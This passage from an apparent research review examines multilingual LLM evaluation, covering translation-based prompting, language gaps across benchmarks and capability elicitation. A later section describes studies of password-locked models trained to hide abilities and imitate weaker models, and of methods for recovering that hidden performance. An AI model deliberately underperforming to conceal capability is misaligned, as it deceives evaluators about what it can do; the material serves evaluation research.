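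Portuguese is therefore a fairer baseline than English. The average gap from Portuguese across the 16 languages is only 0.016, and Swahili scores 0.016 higher than Portuguese. The gap is larger for Ayacucho Quechua (0.059), Aymara (0.048) and Fon (0.043), a language of Benin. Languages with fewer digital resources tend to have larger gaps (rank correlation 0.59). Tokens per word has almost no relationship with the gap after controlling for digital resources.

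A smaller experiment makes the results for these three languages more worrying. Without the article, four of the models averaged 0.285 on 36 questions, using general knowledge and guesswork. Adding the article raised the score by 0.147 in English, 0.087 in Portuguese and 0.090 in Swahili, but by only 0.026 in Aymara, 0.016 in Quechua and 0.006 in Fon, where the models got almost nothing from the text. Thirty-six questions are too few for exact figures, but the same three languages also had the largest gaps when short passages from FLORES-200 replaced the articles.

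Human raters also preferred answers based on the better-resourced language, choosing them in 61.6% of 138 clear decisions. They compared pairs of answers to the same question without knowing the article's language. Because the raters often disagreed when grading single answers, this result is better evidence for the direction of the gap than for its size.

### Results for leading models

Developers of the strongest models usually report multilingual ability as an average. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that output quality varies by language and lists tests on Global-MMLU and on MILU, which covers Indian languages. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion of the *System Card* gave the averages for the earlier Mythos 5 as 93.2% and 92.9%. These second-hand figures suggest that the typical gap is small, but a high average can hide a low score in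 one language. On a test in 40 languages, an average of 93.2% could mean 94.3% in 39 of them and 50% in the last.

High scores may also reflect general ability more than skill in a language. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) sorted by hand every error that a large Qwen3 model made on popular multilingual tests in 11 languages. Most came from faulty reasoning or missing knowledge, and few from misreading the question. On tests like these, a new model can score higher in every language by being better at maths.

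There is less evidence about longer tasks. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) reports a gap between languages for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro when they act as agents, using tools to carry out a task in several steps. The tasks are machine translations that no one fully checked, so test errors probably account for some of the gap.

LILT avoided translation by having native speakers write 324 command-line tasks in ten languages. Claude Opus 5 completed 73.7% of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash 67.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 64.5%. But each language has different tasks, so we can't tell from these scores whether a model would have done better in English. That comparison is possible with a separate LILT collection of 92 coding tasks in 31 languages, which includes English translations.

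The ten languages in the first LILT test are Arabic, Chinese, Czech, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Serbian, Spanish and Turkish. Da Silva and Eicher found the largest gaps in Fon, Aymara and Quechua. None of these three languages is in the first LILT test, in MGSM, or among the 15 checked languages of Multilingual GSM-Symbolic. Apart from Arabic, the only African language in any of these sets is Swahili, which is in MGSM.

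## Where translation helps and where it hurts

The language gaps that remain on corrected tests are mostly in languages with little text, which are also where translation helps recent models most. Wu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B on Global-MMLU in ten languages. The table gives percentage accuracy for eight of them.

| Language | DeepSeek: direct | DeepSeek: translated | Llama: direct | Llama: translated |
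|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.4 | 86.0 | 79.5 | 78.5 |
| German | 84.6 | 85.5 | 79.7 | 76.9 |
| Hindi | 83.1 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 76.2 |
| Bengali | 79.9 | 83.0 | 69.8 | 72.9 |
| Korean | 36.1 | 84.8 | 60.5 | 76.5 |
| Sinhala | 72.0 | 80.0 | 54.4 | 67.0 |
| Swahili | 71.7 | 79.2 | 67.1 | 69.8 |
| Yoruba | 39.0 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 43.0 |

Apart from Korean, the gains are largest in Yoruba and Sinhala, while Chinese gets slightly worse in both models. The prompts in the paper's appendix include an English instruction to translate the question and options and then solve the problem in one response, so each model did its own translating. The gains therefore show that self-translation still helps a model much stronger than those in the 2023 experiment.

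But translating may not be what helped. The direct prompts had instructions in the language of the question, while the translation prompts had English ones, so two things changed at once. In a preliminary run on part of the test, Wu and colleagues also tried English instructions with an untranslated question. (They label these results as Llama's, but the scores are far above Llama's elsewhere in the paper and close to DeepSeek's.)

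| Language | Instructions in the question's language | English instructions | English instructions and translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 88.2 | 88.6 | 88.4 |
| Bengali | 83.1 | 85.4 | 85.8 |
| Korean | 36.7 | 86.6 | 86.6 |
| Sinhala | 75.3 | 80.8 | 82.7 |
| Swahili | 75.5 | 79.6 | 81.0 |
| Yoruba | 45.2 | 64.4 | 64.0 |

English instructions alone produced the whole gain in Yoruba and about three quarters of it in Sinhala and Swahili. DeepSeek ran with its reasoning mode on, so it may well have translated the questions in its trace, leaving little for a separate translation step to add.

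It's harder to say why the instructions mattered so much. The model may follow English instructions better, or reason in English more often when it gets them. The translated instructions may also have been poor, since Google Translate produced them. In Bengali, the model scored 83.1% with the first set of translated instructions and 71.3% with a second set, which asked it to plan a strategy first. Llama's 23.9% in Yoruba is slightly below the 25% it would get by guessing, so it probably lost some points by not giving its answers in the required form.

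This also weakens one of the paper's conclusions. Wu and colleagues sorted the questions by how closely each model's translation matched the English original. On the tenth of questions with the worst translations, DeepSeek still scored 67.3% with translation and 53.2% without. They conclude that a language's resource level matters more than the quality of the translation. But a bad translation does little harm when the original question is still in the prompt, and the English instructions could account for much of the 14-point difference.

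### The Korean score

Wu and colleagues' own results weaken their claim that DeepSeek scored low in Korean because of a lack of Korean training data. With English instructions, the model got 86.6% of the untranslated Korean questions right, so it reads Korean well. It also scored 77.6% with the Korean version of the prompt about planning a strategy, so it can follow Korean instructions.

Llama also did unusually badly with the first Korean prompt. On MMLU-ProX, a harder test with up to ten options per question, it scored 40.2% in Korean and 53.4% in Bengali. Two models from different companies are unlikely to share the same odd gap in their training.

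Another clue is that DeepSeek's success with the direct prompt in Korean hardly depended on which question it was asked. The published scores include how often at least one of the two prompts succeeded, so we can calculate how much their successes overlapped. In German, the direct prompt succeeded on 92% of the questions the model got right with translation and 39% of those it got wrong with translation. In Korean, the figures were 37% and 31%. If the model had trouble reading Korean, it should still have done much better on easy questions than on hard ones.

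The fault is therefore probably in that one Korean prompt or in how the scoring program read the replies. The instructions required the last line to be exactly the word "Answer" and a letter. If Google Translate changed that line, the program may have missed many correct answers. The paper doesn't include the responses, so this is only a guess.

Excluding Korean, DeepSeek gains 4.9 points on average. Yoruba accounts for about half of that gain, and the average over the other eight languages is 2.7 points.

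### Inuktitut and Giriama

None of these ten languages is among the least covered. Inuktitut, an Inuit language of northern Canada, has so little text online that *BYOL* puts it in a group for which training a model directly is currently infeasible. This group includes languages with up to five million words in FineWeb2.

The researchers, who work at Microsoft, built a dedicated translator instead. They started with human translations from the records of Nunavut's legislature, children's books and news articles. They then created more training data through back-translation, using a first version of the translator to translate ordinary text from one language into the other and pairing each text with its translation. When translating into English, the finished translator scored 32.8 on BLEU, compared with 29.2 for Microsoft's commercial translator and 12.0 for GPT-5, or 14.8 when GPT-5 was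 given five sample translations.

The translator was tested on an expert Inuktitut translation of Global MMLU-Lite, a smaller version of Global-MMLU. Models were less than half as accurate on the Inuktitut questions as on the English ones. When the translator put the questions into English first, accuracy rose by 11.5% for GPT-5 and 14.6% for GPT-4o (probably percentage points). Most of the gap to English remained, presumably because the translator still makes many mistakes.

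GPT-5 could not have translated the questions nearly as well itself, so most of this gain probably came from the translator's knowledge of Inuktitut. The translator is much weaker when translating into Inuktitut, with a BLEU score of 16.3, so a user who needs the answer in Inuktitut would get a less reliable one.

Models do worse in Giriama, a Bantu language of coastal Kenya, than in English, but no study has tested whether translating the prompt helps. For *LAG-MMLU* (Etori, Lu and colleagues, 2025), native speakers translated 500 questions from MMLU, the English test on which Global-MMLU is based. OpenAI's o1 got 92.8% right in English and 70.8% in Giriama, while DeepSeek-V3 got 87.6% and 49.8%. The English questions are in effect reference translations of the Giriama ones, so a perfect translator could recover 22 points for o1 and 38 for DeepSeek-V3.

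Some of the gap closed without translation. GPT-4o's score in Giriama rose from 53.2% to 62.3% when it reasoned step by step and, apparently, saw five solved examples, while its English score rose by only 0.9 points. It therefore had some ability in Giriama that the plain prompt did not elicit.

### Why the pattern changed after 2023

Among the largest models in the 2023 experiment, self-translation helped more in high-resource languages. DeepSeek-V3.1 gains almost nothing from it in those languages but a lot in Yoruba. Both results could be right if self-translation helps most when a model knows a language well enough to translate it but not to work well in it directly.

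A rough formula shows why. Let $t$ be the share of questions that the model translates well enough, $e$ its accuracy in English and $d$ its accuracy with direct prompting. If a badly translated question always leads to a wrong answer, then

$$\text{gain} \approx t\,e - d$$

Suppose a model solves 90% of maths problems in English, and can solve a translated problem only if the translation is right. In a language it barely knows, it might solve 5% of problems directly and translate 10% properly, so translating first would raise its score to 9%, a gain of 4 points. In a language it knows fairly well, it might solve 45% directly and translate 80% properly, for a gain of 27 points. In a language it knows very well, the figures might be 87% and 97%, for a gain of less than one point.

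Liu and colleagues provide a partial test of this, since they used the same prompts on a weaker and a stronger model. The table gives percentage accuracy on MGSM. In the third column, the model reasons step by step in the language of the question. In the fourth, it is prompted to restate the question in English and then solve it (the cross-lingual-thought prompt).

| Model | Languages | No translation | Model translates | Google translates |
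|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | high-resource | 35.5 | 49.0 | 55.5 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | low-resource | 5.6 | 8.4 | 50.0 |
| ChatGPT | high-resource | 65.1 | 70.4 | 74.7 |
| ChatGPT | low-resource | 27.1 | 50.1 | 72.7 |

Llama 2 gained 13.5 points in high-resource languages and 2.8 in low-resource ones. ChatGPT showed the opposite pattern, gaining 5.3 points in high-resource languages and 23.0 in low-resource ones. Llama 2 could solve the maths problems written in low-resource languages once Google had translated them, so its difficulty was in reading or translating them.

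The older results therefore look like an earlier stage of the same process. As models improve, Swahili moves from the languages they can't translate to those where translating helps, and eventually to those where it makes little difference. Results in other languages also fit the first group. LLaMA 30B did worse on Telugu stories after translating them, and Qwen3-4B did worse in Yoruba and Zulu after training that taught it to translate for itself.

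But in the fourth column, the model reasons in English as well as restating the question. Reasoning in English by itself raised ChatGPT's score on low-resource languages from 27.1% to 47.1%, and most of DeepSeek's gains came from English instructions. So for languages in which a model has middling competence, the evidence is stronger for moving the work into English than for translating the question.

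Nobody seems to have measured the whole curve with one model and one set of prompts. Inuktitut would be a good test. If the idea is right, GPT-5 should gain much less from its own translations than from the dedicated translator's, but *BYOL* doesn't report this comparison.

### Questions tied to a culture

All the gains so far come from tests first written in English. Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built *CulturALL*, a test of 2,610 questions in 14 languages about everyday situations in 51 countries and regions. People wrote some of the questions in their own or a well-known language, and language models drafted and revised others. Translating the questions into English lowered the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search turned on, from 44.48% to 36.40%.

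One type of question, written in Chinese, is about choosing flowers around a festival in late August. To answer it, a model has to realise that the festival is Chinese, recall its customs and know what different flowers mean in China. The scenarios are written to avoid obvious hints, so the language is often the best clue to the country, and a faithful English translation removes it.

Lin and colleagues suggest this explanation but didn't test it. GPT-4o translated the questions and may have made mistakes, although people checked the translations. Web search could also have caused part of the loss. It raised Gemini's score by 6.6 points on the original questions, and an English question may lead to English searches that miss local pages. Adding the country's name to each translation would be a simple way to check how much the missing clue matters.

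Translation helps less with proverbs. *ADAGE* (Haj Ahmed and Grissom, 2026) tests whether a model can read a short story and pick the proverb that fits it. In one Japanese question, a teacher checks exam papers twice for typing errors, and the right answer is a proverb about tapping a stone bridge before crossing it. Fourteen open models scored 12 to 52 points lower in Arabic, Amharic and Japanese than on a similar English test.

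Haj Ahmed and Grissom argue that translation generally can't preserve such reasoning, because the translated words lack the shared associations. This is plausible for an Arabic proverb about roasting a falcon, but they didn't test the models on translated questions. The English test also uses different stories and proverbs, so some of the gap may come from one test being harder than another.

Translating a prompt can help even when the question is about culture. In the scores that Wu and colleagues report, excluding Korean, the translation prompt gives an average gain of 5.1 points on the questions that Global-MMLU marks as culturally sensitive and 3.4 on the rest. This may be because many MMLU questions assume knowledge of American law, history or customs.

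One question that Etori and colleagues had translated into Giriama asks what type of ocean Columbus sailed in 1492, according to a nursery rhyme. The answer is "blue", which rhymes with the "two" in 1492 in English. The rhyme is lost in Giriama, where the word is *buluu*, but translating the question back into English restores it. Translating into English can therefore restore useful clues to a question originally written in the United States, but it can also remove them from one written in Japan.

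### Tasks that copy from a text

Some tasks require the exact words of a passage, and translation can lose these even when it keeps the meaning. Suppose a German passage dates a castle to "im frühen 12. Jahrhundert", and a model that reads the passage in English answers "in the early 12th century". Translating this answer back into German could give "Anfang des 12. Jahrhunderts". The answer is right, but only one of its four words matches the original exactly, so a score based on shared words would be 0.25 out of 1.

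Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond English*, found large losses of this kind with GPT-3.5. They used word overlap to score answers to questions about a passage that contains the answers. Based on the percentages they report, the Russian score was about 0.65 with direct prompting and 0.17 when Google Translate translated the whole prompt into English. GPT-3.5 surely didn't understand the English passage that much worse, so most of the drop must come from the wording of the answers or from some other fault in translating and scoring them.

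They also cite Intrator and colleagues (2024), who found that direct prompting did better than full translation on question answering.

Keeping the original passage in the prompt seems to prevent most of this loss. Wu and colleagues tested this on XQuAD, a similar test, in Chinese, Spanish, German and Hindi. DeepSeek averaged 86.7% with direct prompting and 87.1% with the translation prompt. Llama 3.3 still dropped from 84.5% to 80.1% in Hindi, but changed by less than a point in German and Spanish.

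Translation can also hurt summaries that users need in their own language, because the text is translated twice. Liu and colleagues had Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B-Chat summarise Chinese news. It scored 41.3 on overlap with a human summary when it worked in Chinese, and 31.3 when Google Translate turned the article into English and the summary back into Chinese. Some of the ten-point gap probably comes from different wording rather than worse summaries.

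### Models trained on less English

Yi-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, and Qwen1.5 are strong in English and Chinese. Liu and colleagues compared them with ChatGPT and Llama 2 on M3Exam, which contains real school exam questions from several countries. They chose questions on language and social science, which are likely to need local knowledge. For example, one question is about a Swahili proverb.

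Translation into English lowered the scores of Qwen1.5 and Yi on the Chinese questions. Both models already handled Chinese well, so translation could help little, and it introduced errors and unnatural wording. In other languages, translation often still helped both models, especially Yi.

Llama 2 did better with translation in every language, even on these exams. Liu and colleagues infer that its main weakness was language comprehension rather than cultural knowledge. Translation can therefore remove useful cultural clues and still improve a model's results overall, because the model understands the question better.

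On maths, translation made little difference to Qwen1.5 but helped Yi. With step-by-step working, Qwen1.5 solved 83.2% of the Chinese MGSM problems directly and 81.6% after translation with Google Translate, a difference of four problems. Yi's score rose from 65.2% to 71.2%.

The share of English in a model's training data does not by itself determine whether translation helps. Llama 3.3 comes from a family whose training data was overwhelmingly English, yet on MMLU-ProX the translation prompt lowered its score from 63.8% to 57.8% in Chinese, from 66.0% to 59.9% in Spanish and from 65.4% to 58.7% in German. DeepSeek's scores changed by less than a point in all three languages.

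One possible reason is that Llama has to write out translations of as many as ten options before it starts on the problem, which gives it more chances to make a mistake or break the required format. DeepSeek can work through the question in its reasoning trace first. On the easier Global-MMLU, which has four options, Llama lost only 1.0 to 2.8 points in the same languages.

### Translating only part of a prompt

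A prompt can be partly translated, for example by leaving the passage in Hindi and putting everything else in English. Mondshine and colleagues call this selective pre-translation. They divide a prompt into four parts: the instruction, the material to work on, any solved examples, and the language of the answer. Each part can be in English or in the original language, which gives $2^4 = 16$ combinations with examples and $2^3 = 8$ without, for a total of 24.

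They tested these combinations in 35 languages, about eleven per task, mainly with GPT-3.5. The best combination beat full translation in 92% of languages and direct prompting in 90%. But they chose the best of 24 scores separately for each language, using the same 250 questions to choose and to report, which inflates the method's results. Even if all 24 combinations were equally good, the highest score would usually beat any particular one by chance.

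Their averages over many combinations are more reliable. Models did better at finding an answer in a passage, or picking out the names of people and places, when the passage stayed in its original language. The correlation between keeping the original language and performance was about 0.3 for both tasks, and close to zero for summarizing and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Instructions worked slightly better in English. For low-resource languages, GPT-3.5 wrote better summaries in English, even after Google Translate translated them into the original language.

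This pattern makes sense if each part of the prompt serves a different purpose. The passage has to stay untranslated if the model must copy exact words from it. The instruction only has to be clear, and a summary needs to be in the language the model writes best.

In *How and Where to Translate?*, Gupta, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) studied a task that a customer service system might perform. The model reads a user's request in French or Hindi and copies the matching description from a list. The researchers always kept the request in the user's language and translated other parts of an English prompt into that language. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the English prompt, in per cent.

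| Model | Language | Instructions translated | List translated | Everything translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | French | -13.6 | -7.3 | -32.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hindi | -6.7 | -4.9 | -10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | +6.6 | -12.5 | -13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hindi | +5.4 | -12.8 | -2.2 |
| BLOOMZ-7B | French | +1.1 | +6.5 | +13.4 |
| BLOOMZ-7B | Hindi | +3.2 | -1.9 | -7.1 |

No single combination of English and the user's language suits every model, even on one task in one language. Llama did best with as much English as possible. Qwen did better with instructions in the user's language but worse when it had to copy a description in that language. For French, BLOOMZ, which its developers trained for many languages, did best when the whole prompt was in French. The models were small and often wrong, and these three got at most 44% right on the English prompt. Part of the difference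 may come from how exactly they copied the text.

### Choosing between two routes

If translation helps with some questions and harms others, a system that always chose the better method for each question should do better than either method alone. Wu and colleagues estimated the limit for such a system by counting a question as solved if DeepSeek got it right either directly or with translation. They report an average of 88.3% on Global-MMLU, although their scores for the ten languages average 87.5%. The translation prompt alone scored 81.7%.

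Much of the difference could be luck, because each question has only four options. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions in either language and guesses the rest. Each method then scores

$$k + \tfrac{1}{4}(1-k)$$

The chance that at least one of two independent guesses is right is $1 - (3/4)^2 = 7/16$, so the combined score is

$$k + \tfrac{7}{16}(1-k)$$

If $k$ is 76%, each method scores 82% and the combination scores 86.5%, a rise of 4.5 points, even though the model understands the same questions in both languages. Real guesses are less independent, since a model may favour the same wrong option both times, so the true effect of luck is probably smaller.

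Results on the harder test, MMLU-ProX, support this explanation. Its questions have more answer options, so a second guess is less likely to be right. In the nine languages that both tests cover, direct prompting solved 31% of the questions that the translation prompt had missed on Global-MMLU, and 22% on MMLU-ProX.

Choosing the better method has also proved difficult. When Wu and colleagues let the model decide whether to translate, it scored 82.8% in the preliminary run, compared with 84.0% when it always translated. They also trained a small classifier to choose between the two finished responses, using features such as how many words each shared with the question. It scored 82.3% on the main test, only 0.6 points better than always translating, and needed both responses every time. No classifier can predict which of two guesses will be lucky, so we would expect a small gain if luck accounts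 for much of the difference.

To set a fairer limit, one could run the same prompt twice and count how often at least one answer was right. Only the amount by which 87.5% exceeds that rate could come from using two languages, and it may be small. In the earlier test of Qwen2.5-72B on hard science questions, using four languages beat repeating the English prompt by only about four points.

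## Telling unused ability from missing ability

A gain from translation can show that a model had ability it wasn't using, but only if the translation didn't supply that ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) makes this distinction for prompts in general. In the paper's terms, a model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it with some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively provide the capability. In the paper's example, if the task is to translate French words into English, it's reasonable to tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but not to put a French-English dictionary in the prompt.

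Self-translation is reasonable in this sense because the model writes the English itself. The prompts in which Lu, Li and Lam inserted the English meaning of each word are reasonable for testing maths, but not for testing whether a model can answer questions in Igbo. So an evaluator has to decide which capability a test is meant to measure before deciding how much help to allow the model.

### Measured capability as a lower bound

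Let $E$ be the set of elicitation methods that an evaluator tries, and $s(e)$ the model's accuracy with method $e$. The measured capability is the best of these scores:

$$C_E = \max_{e \in E} s(e)$$

Adding another method to $E$ can raise this number but can't lower it. The number is therefore a lower bound on what the model could do with the best possible method, which may still be undiscovered. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes it as common knowledge in AI evaluation that tests give only a lower bound on capability.

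As part of each method, the evaluator chooses the language of the question, instructions, reasoning trace and answer, and who or what does any translating. In the preliminary run by Wu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.1's best score on Yoruba questions was 64.4%, with English instructions, so that is its measured capability. An evaluator who had tried only Yoruba instructions would have measured it as 19 points lower.

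Greenblatt and colleagues point out that it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because a better prompt may exist but be difficult to find. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, add that a model with an unused skill can start from the same score as a model without it.

Capability can also sensibly be defined by average performance instead of the best score. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present only if the model's average performance over many prompts is clearly above a baseline and holds up under small changes in wording. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability, recommends that evaluators state what a higher score is supposed to mean, since different theories lead them to measure things that aren't directly comparable.

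### Three claims about the same model

Call the under-trained language L. A test may support any of these claims:

- **The model can solve the problem.** The evaluator may use any wording in any language, including the English original.
- **The model can solve the problem when asked in L.** The evaluator may try many methods, but they have to start from the question in L, and nothing may supply its meaning from outside.
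- **The model will solve the problem for an ordinary user of L.** The evaluator has to use the prompts and settings that such users have.

For ordinary users, the typical score matters more than the best one. Someone with a question about a contract won't try ten prompts and has no answer key for picking the best response. Even within one language, users can get worse answers than a model is able to give. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding that some models gave worse answers to people who introduced themselves as uneducated.

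Current guidance for evaluators makes a similar distinction. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), NAAIMES, an international network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends scoring all models by the same criteria. It allows different prompts for different models when the aim is to find out what each can do. Poor results with one prompt are weak evidence of what a model could do with a better one. If the aim is to predict how useful a model will be to customers, the prompts should resemble what customers write.

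According to the guidance, evaluators should also check whether what they are measuring has components, and measure each one separately. A maths test in Swahili measures at least the ability to read Swahili and the ability to do maths.

### A worked ladder of scores

Suppose a model takes the same maths test in four ways. The scores in this table are invented.

| How the model gets the question | Score (%) | Gain over the row above | Simplest explanation of the gain |
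|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting in L | 40 | | |
| Self-translation | 55 | 15 | Ability that the model had but wasn't using |
| External translation | 70 | 15 | Translation skill that the model lacks |
| English original | 88 | 18 | Errors left by the external translator |

The model also fails 12% of the problems in English, for reasons unrelated to L.

The number to report depends on the claim. The model can solve at least 88% of the problems, and at least 55% when asked in L. An ordinary user of L gets correct answers to about 40% of them, or about 70% if the user or the app runs the question through a translator first.

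The gap between L and English is 48 points, but only 15 of those points are evidence of unused ability in L. An evaluator who attributed the whole gap to elicitation would overstate the unused ability about threefold.

Self-translation doesn't always raise a model's score. LLaMA 30B did worse on Telugu stories after translating them itself, so its measured capability in Telugu is still its score on the untranslated stories. Self-translation gave no sign of unused ability in this case, though another method might have.

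*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) makes a similar comparison for models that process images as well as text. It distinguishes a model's natural capability, its success rate without help, from its intrinsic capability, its success rate when given the correct results of the earlier steps. If understanding the question is the earlier step, the natural capability in the invented example is 40% and the intrinsic capability is 88%. The paper also measures what happens when the supplied results are wrong. An evaluator could similarly pair the question in L with an English translation that is deliberately wrong in a way that changes the answer. A model that still answered the original question correctly would have to be relying on the text in L.

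### Controls for the ladder

The 15-point gain from self-translation may come partly from extra computation, in which case more reasoning in L might have worked just as well. To test this, the model could be asked to reword the question in L before solving it.

Mistakes in the L version of the test may explain part of the jump to 88%. To check, a bilingual person who has never seen the original could translate the L version into English without correcting any apparent mistakes. If the model does worse on this new translation than on the original, the L version is probably faulty, although the new translator may have made mistakes too.

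With these two controls, the invented ladder might look like this:

| How the model gets the question | Score (%) | What the gain over the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting in L | 40 | |
| Model rewords the question in L | 44 | Extra computation |
| Self-translation | 55 | Moving the question into English |
| External translation | 70 | The translation system's better knowledge of L |
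| New human translation from L | 82 | The translation system's mistakes |
| English original | 88 | Faults in the L version of the test |

The gain from translating the prompt into English is now 11 points instead of 15, and 6 of the 18 points previously attributed to the translator come from the test.

Those 11 points could still have several causes, so the evaluator also needs to vary the language of the instructions, the reasoning and the answer separately. The program that scores the answers needs to accept the number formats of both languages.

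It is also possible to keep the content of the reasoning fixed. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) took reasoning traces that a model had written in Swahili or Telugu, translated them into English, and inserted them when the model answered questions in other languages. The model usually did better with the English versions than with the original traces. The steps were supposed to be the same in both, so the model seems to make better use of reasoning written in English. (The translation may also have tidied up some badly written steps.)

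The difference between two average scores hides what happens to individual questions. If self-translation raises accuracy from 40% to 55%, it may have corrected 15 wrong answers per hundred questions and introduced no new errors, or corrected 25 and introduced 10. In the second case, the model solved 65 of the hundred questions with at least one method. Some of those successes may be luck, so the evaluator should run each method several times and look for questions that the model solves reliably with one method but not the other.

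The stages can also affect each other. A model that reasons well may detect that a mistranslated problem makes no sense and infer the intended meaning, as most models did with the MGSM question in which Tuesday had become Thursday. A small gain from a better translation therefore doesn't prove that the old one was accurate. The same errors might lower a weaker model's score much more.

### Choosing the method on separate questions

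The measured capability is a reliable lower bound only if the evaluator doesn't pick the best method on the same questions used to report its score. Suppose ten methods all have a true accuracy of 50%, and the evaluator tries each on 250 questions. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{250}} \approx 0.032$$

or 3.2 points. The highest of ten independent scores is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the winner would score about 55%. The evaluator would seem to have found 5 points of unused ability when there was none. (All the methods face the same questions, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, and the real error would be smaller.)

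The usual solution is to improve the prompts and tools on a development set of questions, then report the model's score on a separate test set. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, recommends this in its elicitation guidelines. If the model scores much higher on the development set, the evaluators may have fitted their method to those particular tasks. In the invented example, the evaluator would use the development set to choose between self-translation and other methods that need no outside help, then report only the chosen method's test score as the capability in L.

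METR also asks evaluators to read the failed attempts and sort them into spurious and real failures. A failure is spurious if it is easy to fix and has little to do with the model's underlying ability. Failures caused by faulty scoring are always spurious, so a correct answer written in Bengali digits should count as a success. Real failures have no obvious fix, and evaluators should leave them in the score if they remain on the test set.

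Under METR's guidelines, failures caused by missing knowledge are spurious if adding the same text to every prompt would fix them, and real if each task needs its own hint. By this standard, if a model succeeds when told to translate every question into English first, its earlier failure was spurious, but if it needs someone to explain that *miale* means flashes of light, the failure was real. METR describes these categories as informed guesses that it hasn't tested experimentally, and it designed them for longer, more autonomous tasks than answering exam questions.

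### Translation and other means of elicitation

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists several ways to improve a trained model's performance. Evaluators can write better prompts, give the model tools such as a command line, have it produce several answers and choose the best, or put it inside a scaffold, a program that guides it through a task in steps. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance by the same amount as using five to twenty times the training compute.

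Self-translation needs only an extra request or instruction, and it works on commercial models whose internals the evaluator can't access. Voting over many answers takes far more computation, and fine-tuning usually requires access to the model's parameters or a paid training service.

Combining the methods can add more than the sum of their separate gains. In the tests by Elhady and colleagues, self-translation alone added 2.2 points to Qwen2.5 7B's average score, voting over 32 direct answers added 6.6, and doing both added 13.5. An evaluator who stopped after trying each method separately would have missed much of that improvement.

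None of these results shows how much ability remains hidden, because nobody knows the model's true limit. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding abilities they knew a model had. They trained the model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the hidden abilities without the password.

Fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long responses, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because the model learns so little from each one. Training on examples from one area of maths also recovered hidden performance in the others. When the examples came from a weaker model, they were often wrong, and performance usually stayed well below the hidden level however many examples were used.

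Reinforcement learning was less reliable because it can only reinforce good answers that the model already gives some of the time. It did worse in maths, where the locked model almost never gave one. Similarly, if a model reads Yoruba so badly that it solves almost none of the Yoruba problems, reinforcement learning may fail to improve it even if it has some relevant ability.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij et al., 2025) used this approach to compare elicitation methods. It tested ordinary password-locked models and a new kind trained to hide its skill more robustly. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the actual ability of both kinds, but steering the model's internal state did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the skill of the more robust models. The paper also found signs that combining methods helps, and it recommends fine-tuning wherever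 possible.

This suggests that an evaluator shouldn't conclude much from a few failed prompts, particularly on tasks that require long answers. But the ranking of methods may not carry over to languages. Steering did help with simple facts in tests by Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues.

A model that answers Yoruba questions well with English instructions and badly with Yoruba ones resembles a locked model. Both can do the task, but something in the prompt determines whether they do. The resemblance is closer in one of Greenblatt and colleagues' variations, where the trigger was the prompt's format instead of a password. Fine-tuning gave similar results with either trigger. Unlike a locked model, a model that misreads a question because it doesn't know what *miale* means is missing knowledge it needs to understand the question.

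### Fine-tuning on a few examples in L

A small amount of training in L can help show which of these problems a model has. Suppose an evaluator trains the model on 50 solved problems in L and its score rises from 40% to 60%. Fifty are far too few to teach it the language, so the model probably already had most of the ability behind the gain. If the score rises only after several hundred thousand examples, the training more likely taught the model something new.

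*Bits That Count* supports this interpretation. It finds that bringing out an existing skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and that a single example is sometimes enough to bring the skill out. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures the size of the change to the model instead of the amount of data, and finds that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

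*Bits That Count* uses a measure called excess description length, which Donoway and colleagues define. Before training on each example, the researcher records the model's loss, a measure of how surprised it is by the correct answer. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $L$ is the average loss of the final model on new questions, then

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - L)$$

For instance, suppose two models each start with a loss of 2 bits per answer and end with 0.5 after 10,000 examples. If the first model's loss drops to 0.5 after five examples, its total excess over the final loss is $5 \times 1.5 = 7.5$ bits. If the second model's loss falls steadily over all 10,000, its average excess is 0.75 bits and its total is about 7,500 bits. Both models improve by the same amount, but the second needed a thousand times as much information from the training.

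Donoway and colleagues show that a model may improve early in training just by learning the format of the answers, so a quick gain does not always come from unused ability. Greenblatt and colleagues may have seen something similar when they trained their locked models on the weak model's own answers. Performance rose slightly on two of four tasks, though it should not have improved.

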